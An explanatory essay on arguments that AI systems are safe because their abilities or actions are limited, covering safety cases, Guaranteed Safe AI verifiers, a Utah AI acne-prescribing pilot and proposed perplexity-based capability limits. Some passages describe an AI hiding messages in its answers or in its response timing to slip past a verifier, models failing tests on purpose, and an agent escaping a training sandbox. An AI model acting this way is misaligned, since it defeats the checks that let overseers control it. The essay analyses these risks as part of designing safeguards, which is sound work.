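AI developers use versions of the same argument in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system's risks are acceptably low. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) divides these arguments into four kinds. In an inability argument, developers claim that the AI could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even if it tried. In a control argument, they claim that it could not do so given the measures around it. In the third kind, they claim that it could cause a catastrophe but would not, and in the fourth, they rely on the judgment of AI advisers that they have reason to trust.

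Inability and control arguments both depend on the second premise, that the system lacks the means. An inability argument needs evidence about what the model can work out. A control argument relies on limits on the model's actions, so it needs evidence about the connections between the model and the world.

| Claim | Type of limit | Main evidence | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|---|
| The payment agent can't pay an unlisted account | Action | Proof about the enforcement layer | Another route to the bank |
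| A prescribing AI can't order a drug outside its list | Action | Proof about the ordering software | A wrong entry on the list |
| A model can't plan a successful cyberattack | Ability | Failed attempts in tests | Better instructions, new tools or more training |

Testing is a weak way to show that a model lacks an ability. If a model fails all 300 attempts at a dangerous task, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on its success rate per attempt, with 95% confidence. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average would have a 74% chance of failing all 300, but a user who made 1,000 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The testers may also have used poor instructions, or the model may have failed on purpose. The case that a model can't do a task is most convincing when the model fails even at much easier versions of it.

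Song and colleagues distinguish three properties that developers could limit: a system's autonomy, its generality (the breadth of its tasks) and its intelligence (how well it performs them). AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins extremely well, but it does little else and takes no actions. They also argue that a self-driving car better than any human driver would pose a negligible risk of escaping human control, because it could only drive. That is plausible, but limiting generality rules out only some outcomes, and such a car could still hit a pedestrian.

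In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argued that society could get the benefits of highly capable AI from many services, each with a defined task and limited time and resources, without building a single agent that pursues its own goals in the world. One service might design a part, another might test it, and a third might look for flaws, while people decide what to build.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

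The Guaranteed Safe AI programme, which Dalrymple and colleagues set out in 2024, restricts a powerful AI's outputs instead of its abilities. It has three parts: a model of the world, a specification of what must not happen, and a verifier. The AI proposes an action, which takes effect only if the verifier shows that it meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a probability, such as at most a 1% chance that a temperature exceeds a limit.

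An AI could try to hide a message or a harmful side effect in an answer that passes the check. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI can then choose only between giving that answer and giving none, which conveys at most one bit of information. Sorting a list of numbers meets this condition, but planning a delivery route through 20 stops does not if the specification requires only that the van visit every stop. There are 2.4 × 10¹⁸ valid orders, so the AI's choice of route could carry about 61 bits, enough for a short coded message.

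A commenter on the article pointed out that the AI could also send information through how long it takes to answer. The one-bit argument covers only the answer itself, so a designer would also have to make the response time constant and close any similar channels.

Even a limit on a system's actions can depend on a limit on its abilities. The article's programme, for example, is meant for systems capable enough to manipulate people or copy themselves to other computers, but not to discover and exploit new physical principles. A system that could exploit new physics might affect the world in a way that the world model leaves out, and the proof, though still correct for the model, would then be false of the world.

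### An AI that prescribes from a short list

In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. Sunil (2026) reports in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* that the pilot covers only treatments applied to the skin. If conventional software enforces this limit, engineers could prove that the system never prescribes anything else, whatever a patient types or the model infers. That would rule out opioids and isotretinoin, an oral acne drug that can cause severe birth defects.

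The list doesn't ensure that the model chooses correctly from it. The model may prescribe a cream the patient is allergic to, or mistake another skin condition for acne. Utah relies on doctors to catch these errors. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for patients up to the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample.

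If the doctors found no errors among the first 100 patients, the rule of three would put the error rate below 3% with 95% confidence. If they found none among 500, the bound would fall to 0.6%. Both figures assume that the doctors notice every error and that later patients resemble the earlier ones. An error rate near 0.6% may be acceptable for mild creams but not for stronger drugs, so a list that limits the model to mild creams reduces how much evidence is needed to use it.

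The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with the company lasts 12 months. It relaxes certain legal rules for the services the company proposed and specifies that the state does not endorse the technology.

### A proposed limit on how capable AI becomes

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits on AI capability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that people should keep building smarter AI but limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to them. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. The first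 limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which its chief scientist had recommended eight days earlier. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that training models to predict text better is the main source of their intelligence. To compute perplexity, a tester shows a model a text and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. If p₁, …, pₙ are these probabilities, then

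loss = −(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ)/n, and perplexity = e^loss.

If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity on them is 4. This means it is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would set a minimum perplexity for new models.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomes the publication of OpenAI's figures and adds Anthropic's own, but sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. One is that developers measure loss after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The measurement therefore misses what the model gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards the model for solving problems and completing tasks.

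凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149, so the limit would have stopped the less capable model first.

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could make the loss look worse without making the model weaker. The third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports a related warning from Anthropic that companies held at a limit could use the time to find better training methods.

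Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how fast models would improve under a limit on perplexity. Among reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as at the frontier of those models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held elsewhere, the limit would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies directly to the leading companies, especially if a limit pushed all their effort into later training.

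Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures come closer to the outcomes people want to prevent. A perplexity of 4 doesn't imply that a model is unable to do any particular thing, so perplexity doesn't establish the second premise of the capability-limiting argument. Perplexity is more useful as a signal for when to stop and check other evidence.

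The proposal also doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a commentary on *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it a fancy "way of saying there are no limits". This is too harsh on the principle, since a requirement to demonstrate safeguards could stop a company, but it describes the proposal fairly until someone specifies the numerical limits.

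### Objections and replies

A restricted system can cause harm by not acting. For example, a patient whose acne is severe enough to scar may need an oral drug. An AI limited to creams can only refuse or prescribe something too weak, and the patient may go months without effective treatment. Scripted chatbots also sometimes had no suitable reply for a user in trouble.

Designers can reduce this harm by requiring the system to pass such cases to a person by a deadline. For example, a rule that every refused patient's record must reach a clinic within an hour is precise enough for designers to prove that the system follows it, assuming the network works. The proof would not ensure that a doctor is free to read the record. Whether the restricted service does more good than harm also depends on what its users would have without it, which may be a long wait for an appointment.

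Another objection is that people can combine limited tools to do things that none of them can do alone. A program that reads customer files but has no network connection can't leak them, and neither can a program that sends email but can't open files, but an agent that uses both can. Song and colleagues note that some harmful tasks can be broken into harmless steps, so a user could give each step to a different model. This is a problem for Drexler's services, because showing that each one is safe doesn't show that they are safe together.

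Developers can apply a safety requirement to a whole combination of tools. Ten payment agents, each limited to $500 a day, could together spend $5,000 a day, but a shared limit would hold them to $500. Software can also track information from customer files and keep it out of emails. These methods work when one organisation controls all the tools. Nobody controls every model and program available to the public, so nobody can prove much about all their possible combinations.

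In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that it takes very little to turn a tool into an agent. Someone can ask the tool for the best next action, written as commands for a robot, send those commands to the robot, and repeat. This objection is sound for a tool that can answer any question, but weaker for one with a narrow output. Running the acne system in a loop would produce more prescriptions for creams, but not for any other drug.

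In a comment on the article defending the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, one of its co-authors replies that people don't need AI systems with goals of their own. An AI could accept only formally stated problems and return solutions with proofs. This would help with many problems in engineering and mathematics, but it wouldn't stop somebody else from building the loop. The co-author therefore also wants protections in the machines that carry out commands, so that a robot, for example, checks each command itself no matter which AI sent it.

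Hatfield-Dodds's other main objection is that explicit software is unlikely to outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best. He would gladly use it where it does, but elsewhere he expects people to keep using learned models, and somebody still has to deal with the risks of those models. The difficulty of defining a pedestrian in terms of pixels supports his view, as does the fact that CaMeL completes fewer tasks with its policies on.

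Guaranteed Safe AI avoids part of this objection because it keeps the learned model and checks what the model proposes. A power company could let a model search for a cheaper way to run its grid and still reject any plan that might overload a line. This approach only helps with work whose results software can check. Another commenter on the article asked what fraction of economically valuable work meets that condition if each solution must also be provably unique. Sorting and scheduling problems with a single best answer would qualify, but legal advice, teaching and most writing would not.

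Competition also affects whether anyone accepts a restriction. OpenAI reports that pausing training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, had "a real competitive cost". It argues for shared limits so that careful companies don't fall behind careless ones. A law can have the same effect as shared limits in a narrow field. Utah's agreement relaxes the rules only for the services in Nolla Health's proposal, so the company can't use it to offer an AI with no limits on which drugs it prescribes.
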